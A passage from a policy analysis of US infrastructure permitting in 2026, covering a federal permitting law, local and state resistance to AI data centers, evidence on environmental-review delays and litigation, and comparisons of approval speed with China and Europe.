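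Bookbinder (2026), in a memo on the original bill, argues that agencies will put as little effort as possible into a study if its faults cannot stop a project. The reasoning that explains the long documents also supports this claim. If construction continues after a lost case, $D$ is close to zero for the developer, so extra studies cannot save time, however likely the agency is to lose. Supporters want agencies to drop studies that are padding, while critics fear that agencies will also drop studies that would have found something, such as a route that avoids a town's water supply. Neither side has good evidence on how often each happens.

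Bookbinder also concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA errors, because the agency usually approves the same project again. Cox, Castle & Nicholson agree that judges rarely blocked projects on NEPA grounds alone. The new remedies may therefore allow few additional projects to go ahead, and their larger effects may be on lenders' confidence and on how carefully agencies work. Adelman, Engels and colleagues, in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, reject the assumption that federal review causes most delays and failures.

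Critics of the permit protections disagree about their strength. Bookbinder believes they put companies beyond the reach of federal law, because agencies could hardly enforce even the existing permits. Cox, Castle & Nicholson report that others believe the "any applicable law" exception is so broad that a hostile administration could still block wind and solar farms. Courts will have to decide how far the exception extends, and until they do, a lender would be unwise to treat a permit as fully safe.

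### Claims that can still stop work

BAAJA removes vacatur and injunctions as remedies for violations of NEPA and the historic preservation law, but not for violations of every federal law. A court can still issue a preliminary injunction if opponents show a substantial likelihood that a project violates another federal statute, they show irreparable harm, and the usual balancing of interests favors them. Opponents of the solar farm would therefore probably base their case on protections for the tortoise, and they could also argue that the bureau violated the Federal Land Policy and Management Act. A court can still cancel a wetland permit, but only if there is an imminent and substantial danger.

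Endangered species claims have recently succeeded where NEPA claims failed. In March 2026 a federal court in California struck down parts of the government's rules on species consultation but rejected the same plaintiffs' NEPA claims, according to National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026). The ruling widened the range of harms that agencies must consider, which gives opponents more arguments in later cases. In July the government repealed its definition of "harm" to protected animals, but National Law Review's *Repeal of the "Harm" Definition and New Service Memos* (2026) explains that agencies must still consult over projects that may affect those animals.

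Even a successful claim under the Endangered Species Act may not halt work. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland cancelled the wildlife agency's opinion covering all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, but delayed the cancellation so that the agency could write a new one. The new opinion came out in May 2025, and environmental groups sued again the same day. Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026) reports that this second case ended in June 2026 because a government committee had exempted the whole industry from the act. The exemption faces several suits.

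Before BAAJA passed, Law360's *NEPA Reforms Can Fix Permitting Without Weakening Review* (2026) predicted that narrower review would move lawsuits to other statutes and to gaps in the agency's record. As of early December 2026, days after the signing, no court had applied the act, so judges had yet to settle what "direct harm" means and when a state review is similar enough. Opponents can also use state and local law. The data center that the solar farm is meant to supply would stand on private land, and the county could still refuse to permit it.

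## Local and state control over where plants are built

Most data centers and factories on private land never go through a full federal review, because no federal agency has to make a decision large enough to trigger NEPA. State or local agencies issue most air permits, and Congress exempted federal action under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974. The federal permit a builder is most likely to need is for filling wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers has a general permit for small commercial projects, which it reviews once for the whole class instead of site by site. BAAJA raises that permit's limit from half an acre to two acres, according to NRDC, an environmental group that criticized the bill.

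Zoning boards, county councils, state regulators and sometimes voters decide where plants can be built, and any one of them can stop a project. Wartime builders faced fewer of these obstacles because the federal government owned many of the plants, and local zoning generally doesn't bind federal property.

### Zoning boards and county councils

If the zoning already allows a data center on a site, officials check the plans against fixed standards and have to approve plans that meet them. Otherwise the builder needs a rezoning or a conditional permit. An elected council votes on a rezoning much like any other local law, and courts in most states uphold a refusal that has any reasonable ground. A board decides on a conditional permit after a hearing and has to base a refusal on evidence, so the builder has a better chance on appeal. Even if the builder wins, the court often orders a new decision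 instead of granting the permit.

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center that Fortune (2026) values at $16 billion. The developer sued under a Michigan law that bars communities from excluding a legitimate land use altogether, and the township settled within weeks. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to date the start of construction on the first building to May 2026. Few townships can afford a long case against such a developer. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers are suing to reverse local refusals.

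Loudoun County, Virginia, was in a much stronger position. It has about 233 data center buildings, and their property taxes equal roughly 39% of the county budget, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays reports from the Washington Post and Fortune. Amazon paid $427 million for a 122-acre campus there because the zoning seemed to allow data centers, and in July 2026 it filed plans for four. County officials interpreted the zoning differently. Amazon could have sued, but in October it agreed never to build data centers on the land and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million. The county stopped the project without formally refusing it because a long lawsuit would have taken time that Amazon could spend building elsewhere.

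### Voters

Depending on the state, voters may be able to write a limit through an initiative, overturn a council's decision in a referendum, or recall the officials who made it. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the nation's first referendum against data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban that only another public vote can lift.

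The largest group of measures was on the ballot on 3 November. Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from law professors urging the House to reject the bill, that voters had approved 46 of 47 measures to restrict large data centers. The election website Ballotpedia has the same ratio, but its count covers all the measures decided in 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*. For 3 November alone, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states, 40 of which were decided in favor of limits. Other trackers give between 45 and 47 measures for the same day, probably because some towns voted on several questions at once. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, voters limited data centers by rejecting four zoning changes, not by approving a measure. In every count,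 the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the other measures by reporting that voters either banned construction or halted every planned facility. Some were outright bans, but others paused approvals for as little as 180 days or required a public vote on each project. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The most common limit was a cap on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts. That is close to a ban on AI data centers, since the buildings that Cleanview saw start construction in the third quarter averaged about 130 megawatts.

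These towns are not a random sample of the country. Most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized, since citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot. Still, the margins were wide, with 87% support in Perry, and all 18 Ohio communities that voted chose limits. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a Meta data center, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). The recall may influence officials elsewhere more than any of the caps. Some campaigners want moratoria because of the risks of AI itself, but WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports mainly concerns about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water.

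WVXU also expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. In most states, a builder who has a valid permit and has spent substantial money relying on it has a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. A few states grant that right as soon as the builder applies for a permit. New limits therefore encourage developers to apply early and start work quickly, and make fully approved sites more valuable.

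### Air permits and the Memphis turbines

A data center with its own gas turbines, or with many diesel generators for backup, usually needs an air permit before construction starts. For the largest sources, the permitting agency has up to a year after receiving a complete application to decide. Many companies avoid that process by accepting binding limits on operating hours. Opponents can usually appeal a permit to a state or local board and then to a court.

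xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started running its turbines before it had a permit. In 2024 it turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus within a few months. The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department, which issues air permits there, treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit if it stayed for less than 364 days. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, published aerial images that showed 35 turbines. xAI had applied that January for a permit for 15, and the county granted it in July.

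The company then repeated the approach for a second data center, Colossus 2, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there also let the company run the turbines as temporary equipment. In January 2026 the EPA stated that portable turbines were not exempt from air permits. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and in April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over turbines that had been running without a permit. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that 59 unpermitted turbines released thousands of tons of pollutants into predominantly Black communities.

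The penalties were too small to make waiting worthwhile. A violation of the Clean Air Act can cost up to about $124,000 a day, or $45 million for a full year, though a court could count each turbine as a separate violation. A company with $10 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years loses about $167 million for each month they sit idle. If it expects to get a permit eventually, and to pay only a fine for starting early, it can plan its schedule without waiting for the permit. Neighbors breathe the exhaust in the meantime, and they have to give 60 days' notice before they can sue.

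xAI gained time, but it probably made things harder for later builders. Mother Jones traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution objected to the lack of public oversight as well as the pollution.

### State and county moratoria

A moratorium stops approvals for a set time, usually while officials write new rules. Developers have little chance of overturning a short one, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than the pause. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, and most county pauses are much shorter.

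Oregon Governor Tina Kotek imposed a statewide pause on data centers in two steps. On 8 September 2026 she stopped approvals for data centers on state land until July 2027, but said the state lacked the authority for a full moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later she told regulators to stop issuing air and water permits to new or expanding data centers until July. Most large data centers need those permits even on private land, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), so the result was close to the moratorium she had said she could not order. The first order also affected unrelated projects. *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the state transportation department paused 20 applications to lay fiber.

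Some towns wanted the data centers. Umatilla, a small city in eastern Oregon, has more than 20 data center projects in operation or development, about a fifth of the state's total. In October five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the pause, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Oregon law lets a town do this because of financial loss, and city staff feared losing millions in tax revenue. The declaration gave Umatilla no power over state permits, unlike wartime emergencies, which governments used to allocate steel and take land. In it, the council asked the governor to reconsider and authorized the city manager to go to court.

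Maine's legislature passed a pause on data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026 (*Q1 2026*, 2026). After the November elections, Cleanview found that nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Those states hold 41% of planned US data center capacity.

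### The Texas pause on grid connections

A large data center that buys power also needs the utility or grid operator to agree to connect it. State utility commissions oversee this process and the rates customers pay. Developers can challenge a commission's decision in court, but judges usually defer to it on technical questions.

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited all of them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what developers have to disclose, including their finances, owners, water use and plans to limit noise. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power it could allocate to each large project. To take part, most developers had to post $50,000 of security per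 megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 500-megawatt project, that came to $25 million, due ten days before the pause.

Large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the Texas grid's record demand, set in July, was 91 gigawatts. The data center requests alone are more than six times the 65 gigawatts of data center capacity that Cleanview counts as operating in the whole country. Many of these requests must be speculative or duplicates, because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in one. An audit that removed them could get real projects connected sooner, but Governor Abbott's order also delayed those projects while the audit ran.

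National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that the pause may not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT, or to data centers that rely entirely on their own generators. The order therefore gave developers a reason to build gas plants next to their data centers, which raises the same air permit and pollution problems as in Memphis. In August, ERCOT was aiming to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has called for an immediate moratorium, so the delay may continue after the audit is finished.

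### Counting blocked projects

Several organizations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) tracks cancellations through public officials, regulatory filings and local news. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the research firm Relae counts about half as much canceled investment for the third quarter as Heatmap does.

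| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Cancelled after local opposition | Not given | $130 billion |
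| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae attributes seven of its 16 cases to formal denials, four to zoning bans and five to withdrawals by the developer. Withdrawals are the hardest to interpret, because a developer facing protests may also be unable to get power or financing. The dollar figures are also uncertain, because they are announced totals that include chips the company can install elsewhere. Only about 60% of projects disclose a figure, so Heatmap considers its own total an undercount.

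None of these counts shows how much capacity the country lost, because projects can move elsewhere. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt campus and applies in three counties, and only the third agrees. A tracker would record two cancellations and 1,000 megawatts, though the company built its whole campus, perhaps a few months late. Something similar happened in Salem, Oregon, where Kotek stopped a data center on state land in March and the developers then filed plans for private land. The counts also miss projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

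Counting construction starts avoids the double counting. Cleanview found that developers started building 11.7 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 gigawatts in the third, a fall of 28%. The third quarter was still 55% above the same quarter of 2025, and October was the second-busiest month on record. Developers started 38 gigawatts over the past 12 months, twice as much as in the previous 12. By comparison, the 25 projects Heatmap recorded as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

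Local opposition had not stopped national growth by October 2026, though growth might have been faster without it. But construction starts are a late signal because they reflect permissions that developers won months or years earlier. The November votes and the new governors' pauses would affect starts only from 2027. Moving to another state also becomes harder as more states impose limits.

### Who pays for the grid

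Section 2107(a) of BAAJA tries to address one of the main complaints about data centers by preventing utilities from charging households and other businesses for federally regulated grid upgrades that data centers make necessary. If a utility spread the cost of a $200 million transmission upgrade for a data center evenly among two million households, each would pay $100. Under BAAJA, the data center would pay instead.

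The rule doesn't cover everything data centers add to other people's bills. NRDC says it leaves out higher wholesale electricity prices, higher gas bills and more expensive equipment. If new demand raised the price of power by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $50 more each year, which would match the cost of the upgrade after two years. In FOX 5 DC's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*, one Loudoun resident said data centers were paying for their electricity but not for the substations. Whether the new law covers a substation depends on whether the substation belongs to the federally regulated transmission system or to the local network that states regulate. The rule probably doesn't reach most of Texas, because federal regulators don't set transmission rates inside ERCOT.

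A data center can also reduce other customers' bills if it pays a large share of the grid's fixed costs. The utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for 7 gigawatts in Louisiana will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years, according to Tom's Hardware. Entergy wants to sell the power, and its estimate depends on Meta staying long enough to pay for the plants.

Charging data centers for upgrades does nothing about noise, water use or secrecy. Abbott had already told Texas regulators to make data centers pay for their own electric infrastructure, but he still ordered the pause weeks later. Trump has urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", which might help more because a town can see what it gets. Jobs are a weaker selling point because a data center needs few workers once it is built. A factory run by robots would likewise bring its neighbors tax revenue, noise and trucks,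 but hardly any jobs.

### What federal law can override

Congress can override local control. Federal certificates for gas pipelines override local zoning, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires towns to decide on cell tower applications within a reasonable time, give written reasons for a refusal, and ignore radio emissions that meet federal limits. Congress could probably write a similar rule for data centers. NRDC's review of BAAJA for provisions that help data centers lists none that overrides zoning.

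Congress can't order state or county officials to issue permits, because the Supreme Court ruled in the 1990s that the federal government may not make them run its programs. Congress would have to create a federal permit that replaces theirs. The Clean Air Act also generally lets states set stricter limits on power plants and factories than the federal ones, so looser EPA rules would not force Oregon to start issuing permits again. FERC can now approve a power line that a state has refused, but a data center that the line serves would still need the county's consent.

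Developers can avoid zoning by building on federal land. NRDC reports that the administration is considering about 35 data centers there, though a judge halted one in Nevada because the government had skipped the environmental review.

States have more direct power over their own towns and counties. New York has a state office that can approve large solar and wind projects over local objections, and a legislature that wanted data centers could create a similar office for them. Ohio's constitution gives cities some protection against being overridden, but state law can still override local rules in many cases. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local measures, is therefore collecting signatures to add a statewide 25-megawatt limit on data centers to the constitution in 2027, so that the legislature could not repeal it.

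## Estimates of how much time the law adds

The local votes and state pauses of 2026 are too recent to measure the delay they caused. Federal environmental review has a longer record, and most claims about legal delay in the United States rely on one number from it, the time agencies take to finish an environmental impact statement (EIS).

### How long impact statements take

The most frequently quoted figure is 4.5 years, the Council on Environmental Quality's (2018) average for 1,161 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2017. The House Natural Resources Committee (2025) still used it. But the Council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of only 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024.

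More than half of the gap comes from a change in how the council measured review times. The old figure was a mean, which a few very long reviews pull upward, and the median for the same statements was 3.6 years. The old method also counted time until the agency signed its decision, while the new one stops when the study is finished, usually about three months earlier. Under the new method, the median for 2010 to 2018 was 3.2 years, so reviews finished in 2024 were about a year shorter.

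Even that improvement is uncertain, because each year's figure covers only reviews that ended that year. If agencies finish their easy reviews first, the median falls while the hard ones are still running. The council suggests tracking reviews from the year they start, which would require several more years of data.

Some statements also take far longer than the median. Of the 1,903 statements in the council's data, 542 took two years or less and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The median is useful to a company that can choose among many sites, but a region that needs one particular power line should worry about the chance that its statement will take much longer.

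Few energy projects need an impact statement. Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 federal reviews of energy projects in *NEPA by the Numbers*, a study for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. They found that 91% were categorical exclusions, which usually take days or weeks. For clean energy and power lines, the median environmental assessment took 10 months and the median impact statement 33 months. For solar farms, the medians were 12 and 21 months.

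### Why the length of a review is not a delay

A review delays a project by its full length only if nothing else useful can happen in the meantime. Take the earlier example of a permit that takes $P$ months and a transformer that takes $L$ months to arrive, ordered in month $s$. Without the permit, the developer would order on the first day and be ready in month $L$. The delay caused by the law is therefore

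$$D = \max(P,\; s + L) - L = \max(P - L,\; s)$$

Suppose the permit takes 26 months, the median for impact statements finished in 2024. If the transformer takes 36 months to arrive and the developer orders it immediately, the permit adds no delay. If the developer waits for the permit before ordering, the permit adds 26 months. If the transformer takes 12 months and the developer orders it immediately, the permit adds 14 months. The same calculation applies to design, financing or any other work that can run alongside the review.

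The recorded length of a review also includes time when nobody was working on it. A sponsor may run out of money, change the design or put the project aside. The council did not subtract these pauses because agencies don't record them consistently.

Difficult projects tend to have long reviews. A power line through a missile range would have taken a long time to plan under any law, so comparing it with a solar farm on empty land would exaggerate how much time the review adds.

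Leaving out abandoned projects biases the figures the other way. The council excludes statements that agencies withdrew, and no database includes projects that developers never proposed. One analyst of NEPA lawsuits told Heatmap that there was an "unknown graveyard" of power lines that companies did not plan because they expected 14 years of review. Agencies also completed far fewer impact statements, from 1,776 in 1976 to fewer than 170 a year in the 2010s, partly because they learned to design projects to stay below the threshold for one.

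In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) checked the status of 355 projects at least four years after their impact statements were finished. About 47% were operating and 24% were under construction, but 16% were still in planning and 14% had been cancelled. Lawsuits may explain some of these delays and cancellations, but finishing the review was not enough to get a project built.

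The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally defends regulation, concludes from earlier research that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. Zapatka and Landau name financing, agency staffing and supply chains as other causes, but neither they nor anyone else has a good estimate of how much time each one adds.

### How often projects end up in court

Estimates of how often opponents sue depend on which projects researchers count. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents challenge about one NEPA decision in 450, but most NEPA decisions are minor. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 28% of large energy and transport projects with impact statements.

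| Type of project | Number of projects | Average review | Share sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 22 | 2.4 years | 64% |
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 years | 56% |
| Wind farms | 13 | 3.6 years | 38% |
| Power lines | 42 | 3.8 years | 31% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 years | 26% |

The projects with the shortest reviews were sued most often. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private developers, who have their own money at risk, prefer to finish the study quickly and accept the chance of a lawsuit, while public agencies keep revising to avoid one. If they are right, litigation could use up part of the time saved by a shorter review. But the comparison is only between industries, and opponents may have other reasons to sue solar farms more often than highways.

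The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 federal NEPA cases. The median project spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. In just 26% of rulings, judges found a flaw that the agency had to fix. For energy projects, the median time from final approval to final court decision was three years.

Law professor Eric Biber criticizes these figures in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025). The data leave out suits that ended without a reported decision, which were probably shorter, so the median may be too high. He also objects to using the low success rate as evidence that most suits are frivolous, because a win rate is a poor measure of their merits.

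A more direct test is to compare how long projects take to open with and without lawsuits. In *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) followed 92 solar, wind and geothermal projects that went through federal review, 24 of which faced lawsuits. The solar and wind farms operating by the end of 2023 took an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation if they faced a lawsuit and 40.9 months if they didn't.

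That near-tie is misleading because wind farms with lawsuits took about 16 months longer than those without, while solar farms with lawsuits were about 15 months faster. The sued solar farms were probably faster because most of them were hurrying to start construction by September 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees, so they would have been quick even without a lawsuit.

The averages also leave out projects that lawsuits stopped. Fraas and colleagues found that suits caused or contributed to the end of three projects and significantly delayed six others, together about one project in ten. Most of the rest continued during the litigation, and four of the solar farms were operating before the appeals courts ruled.

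Lawsuits can end a project even when the developer wins nearly all of them. Cape Wind, a planned offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, won 31 of 32 lawsuits, according to the Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*, which argues for faster permitting. But the suits lasted six years, and by the end its investors had given up and utilities had cancelled their contracts to buy the power.

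### What rising costs suggest

The law sometimes affects a project's design instead of its schedule. Bennon and Wilson describe a study by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, who found that inflation-adjusted American spending per mile of freeway more than tripled between 1956 and 1993, although the prices of labor and materials hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase was associated with rising incomes and house prices, and the link with income appeared only after 1970. Freeways also gained more curves and more structures such as bridges. Brooks and Liscow think residents had gained more power to demand expensive changes.

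New environmental laws probably gave residents some of that power, and a more complicated road takes longer to build, so some legal delay would be counted as construction time. But the whole construction industry also became less productive. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per worker was 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Neither study can separate NEPA's effect from other causes or show how many months the law added.

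### Equipment, grid connections and construction

Equipment shortages have made legal delay less important for many projects. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. GE Vernova, a major gas turbine maker, started 2026 with about 83 gigawatts of orders and reservations and planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer could expect a wait of about four years.

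| Wait | Recent length | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | 26 months | Median for those finished in 2024 |
| Large transformer | 29 to 33 months | Average in mid-2025 |
| Large gas turbine | About 4 years | One maker's backlog in early 2026 |
| Grid connection for a power plant | More than 4 years | Median from request to operation, plants finished 2018–2024 |
| Construction of a gigawatt data center | 1 to 3.6 years | Estimates from 2025 |

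The last two rows come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The grid figure has the same weakness as the length of an EIS, because it includes time when the developer was getting permits, raising money or building. It also includes some hidden legal delay, since a power plant may be waiting for a new line that is waiting for a permit.

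The typical impact statement now takes less time to complete than the typical transformer takes to arrive. A solar developer who orders a transformer before the review ends may therefore lose no time to the review. Large companies can do this fairly safely because they can order transformers for several projects and send them to whichever one gets its permit first. A small developer with one project can't spread the risk this way, so the same law may delay it by two years.

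### Casa Diablo IV

The long delay at Casa Diablo IV, a 30-megawatt geothermal plant in California, had causes that can be separated. The developer, Ormat, needed federal approval to use public land and state approval for its air emissions.

| Period | What happened | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to August 2013 | Federal agencies study and approve the plant | 2.5 years |
| August 2013 to 2014 | The regional air district approves it under state law | 1 year |
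| 2014 to late 2019 | A labor organization challenges the air approval and wins on appeal | 5 years |
| 2020 to 2021 | The district redoes its study and permit | 1 to 2 years |
| July 2022 | The plant starts operating | |

Fraas and colleagues estimate that the lawsuit and the new permit delayed the plant by about seven years. A rough check gives about five and a half years. The plant opened about 107 months after federal approval, while solar and wind farms without lawsuits took an average of 41 months.

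The local water district brought a second lawsuit, which was settled in 2018. It ran at the same time as the first, so it probably did not delay completion any further. Adding up the length of every suit would overstate the delay.

The state approval seems to have stayed in force until the appeals court ruled, so Ormat might have been able to build earlier at its own risk. Ormat also did not sign contracts for nearly half of the plant's output until 2020. Buyers may have stayed away because of the lawsuit, or Ormat may have had less reason to hurry because it lacked buyers. If the second explanation is right, the law caused less than five and a half years of the delay.

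The federal study took less than half as long as the state lawsuit. A count of EIS durations would include the study but not the lawsuit. BAAJA would probably not have prevented the lawsuit, because the claim relied on California law.

### How much delay to expect

The ranges below estimate how much later a project opens because of the law. They are judgments based on the averages and cases above. They assume developers start other work as early as they reasonably can.

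| Type of project | Likely delay | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Data center or factory on private land, with local support | 0 to 1 year | Weak, because no study follows a representative sample |
| Gas power plant at such a site | 0 to 6 months | Fairly firm while turbines are scarce |
| Solar or wind farm that needs an impact statement | 0 to 2 years, but several years if a lawsuit stops work | Moderate, based on a few dozen projects |
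| Power line across several states | 1 to 10 years | Firm that law often sets the finish date, weak on the number of years |

The range for power lines is wide because the average review already takes longer than the wait for a transformer, and state refusals can add far more time. SunZia took fifteen years to reach construction, though the law did not cause all of that delay. The law's full effect could also be larger than the table shows, since the table leaves out lines that nobody proposed.

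These figures are based on the rules before BAAJA, whose new deadlines could shorten some of the delays. They would also change if factories caught up with demand for equipment, because even a well-prepared solar farm would then have to wait for its review, raising the low end of its range above zero.

Biber recommends listing every proposed project of a given type and recording which face review, which end up in court and which get built. That would give much better estimates than counting lawsuits or finished studies, especially if researchers also recorded when each project had its funding, equipment and grid connection.

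## Approval speed in China, the United States and Europe

American records can't show how long a project would have taken under different law, but comparison with other countries gives a rough idea. At the signing of BAAJA, Trump said China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in the past four years and the United States only one (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). If he meant reactors, the Chinese figure holds up but the American one doesn't.

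The reactor table in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* lists ten units that joined the grid between January 2023 and August 2026. World Nuclear News' *China's Tianwan 7 connected to the grid* (2026) adds an eleventh, on 8 October. One of the eleven, the second Guohe One reactor at Shidaowan, is uncertain because China never announced that it had started. The association estimates that it started around September 2025. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts only one Chinese completion in 2025, as does the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), which conflicts with the association's own table. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report counts two, according to RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*.

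In the same four years the United States connected two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, while China connected 11. Trump's "one" is correct only if it counts plants, and by that measure China opened or expanded seven. Neither comparison shows whether permits explain the gap.

### Matched projects

The table compares projects that are as similar as possible. The starting point for "before construction" varies, because countries record different milestones.

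| Project | Before construction | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| **Long power lines** | | |
| Baihetan–Jiangsu, China, 1,290 miles | 2.3 years from official priority list | 1.6 years |
| SunZia, US, 550 miles | 15 years from application | Under 3 years |
| SuedLink, Germany, 430 miles | About 11 years from first grid plan | About 5 years planned |
| **Reactors, AP1000 design** | | |
| Sanmen 1, China | 4.6 years from government approval of the plan | 9.2 years |
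| Vogtle 3, US | 5 years from license application | 10.1 years |
| **Reactors, EPR design** | | |
| Taishan 1, China | 2.3 years from choice of site | 8.6 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | 1.6 years from application | 17 years |
| **Tesla car factories, to first deliveries** | | |
| Shanghai, China | 6 months from agreement with the city | 1 year |
| Austin, US | Days from announcement | 1.7 years |
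| Grünheide, Germany | 3 months from announcement | 2.1 years |

The gap in time before construction is largest for power lines. The state-owned State Grid plans, builds and owns most Chinese lines, and the central government's approval settles the route across provinces. State Grid invested about 650 billion yuan (some $90 billion) in its grid in 2025. In Germany, the government responded to protests against pylons in 2015 by deciding to put the SuedLink power line underground, so planners had to start much of the route again. The change made the line less unpopular with residents but delayed it by several years.

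The gap is much smaller for reactors. Sanmen 1 in China and Vogtle 3 in the United States share the same Westinghouse design, and China finished its unit less than a year faster. The main cause of delay at Sanmen was faulty American coolant pumps, which permit reform would not have fixed. France approved Flamanville 3 the fastest of the four reactors but took the longest to build it, because of defective welds and other construction problems.

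China pulled ahead by continuing to build reactors. The eleven recent ones took a median of about 64 months from first concrete to the grid, compared with 110 for Sanmen 1. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's short build times to standard designs built in series. Plumer reports in *Trump orders faster build-out of nuclear power plants* that the two Vogtle units together cost $35 billion, twice the first estimate, and came seven years late. American utilities then had little reason to order another, so the crews and suppliers had no second project on which to use what they had learned at Vogtle.

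Faster licensing could still help the next American reactor. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications within 18 months, close to the 17 months China's regulator took to review the Guohe One design.

Tesla's factories in Shanghai, Austin and Germany differ mainly in construction time. Texas let Tesla start almost at once, yet the Austin plant took eight months longer to deliver cars than the Shanghai plant. In Germany, Tesla built under provisional permits and would have had to restore the site at its own expense if the state had refused final approval. The state granted it in March 2022, more than two years after Tesla applied, and the plant delivered its first cars 18 days later. Waiting for approval probably delayed the opening by some months, although Tesla had also changed its application to add a battery plant. Without the provisional permits,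 Tesla would have lost about two years.

No comparable record exists for data centers because they differ too much in size and in how much they reuse existing buildings or power. The countries differ more clearly in grid access than in building permission. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, with no new connections expected until about 2028. Since 2022, China's planners have steered data centers toward western provinces with spare power.

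### How China approves a factory

A Chinese county that wants a battery factory on 80 acres of farmland has to turn the fields into state land and then sell the right to use them. This is because the state owns urban land in China, village collectives own most rural land, and companies can't buy either.

1. The county publishes its plan and a compensation offer, and signs agreements with most of the villagers.
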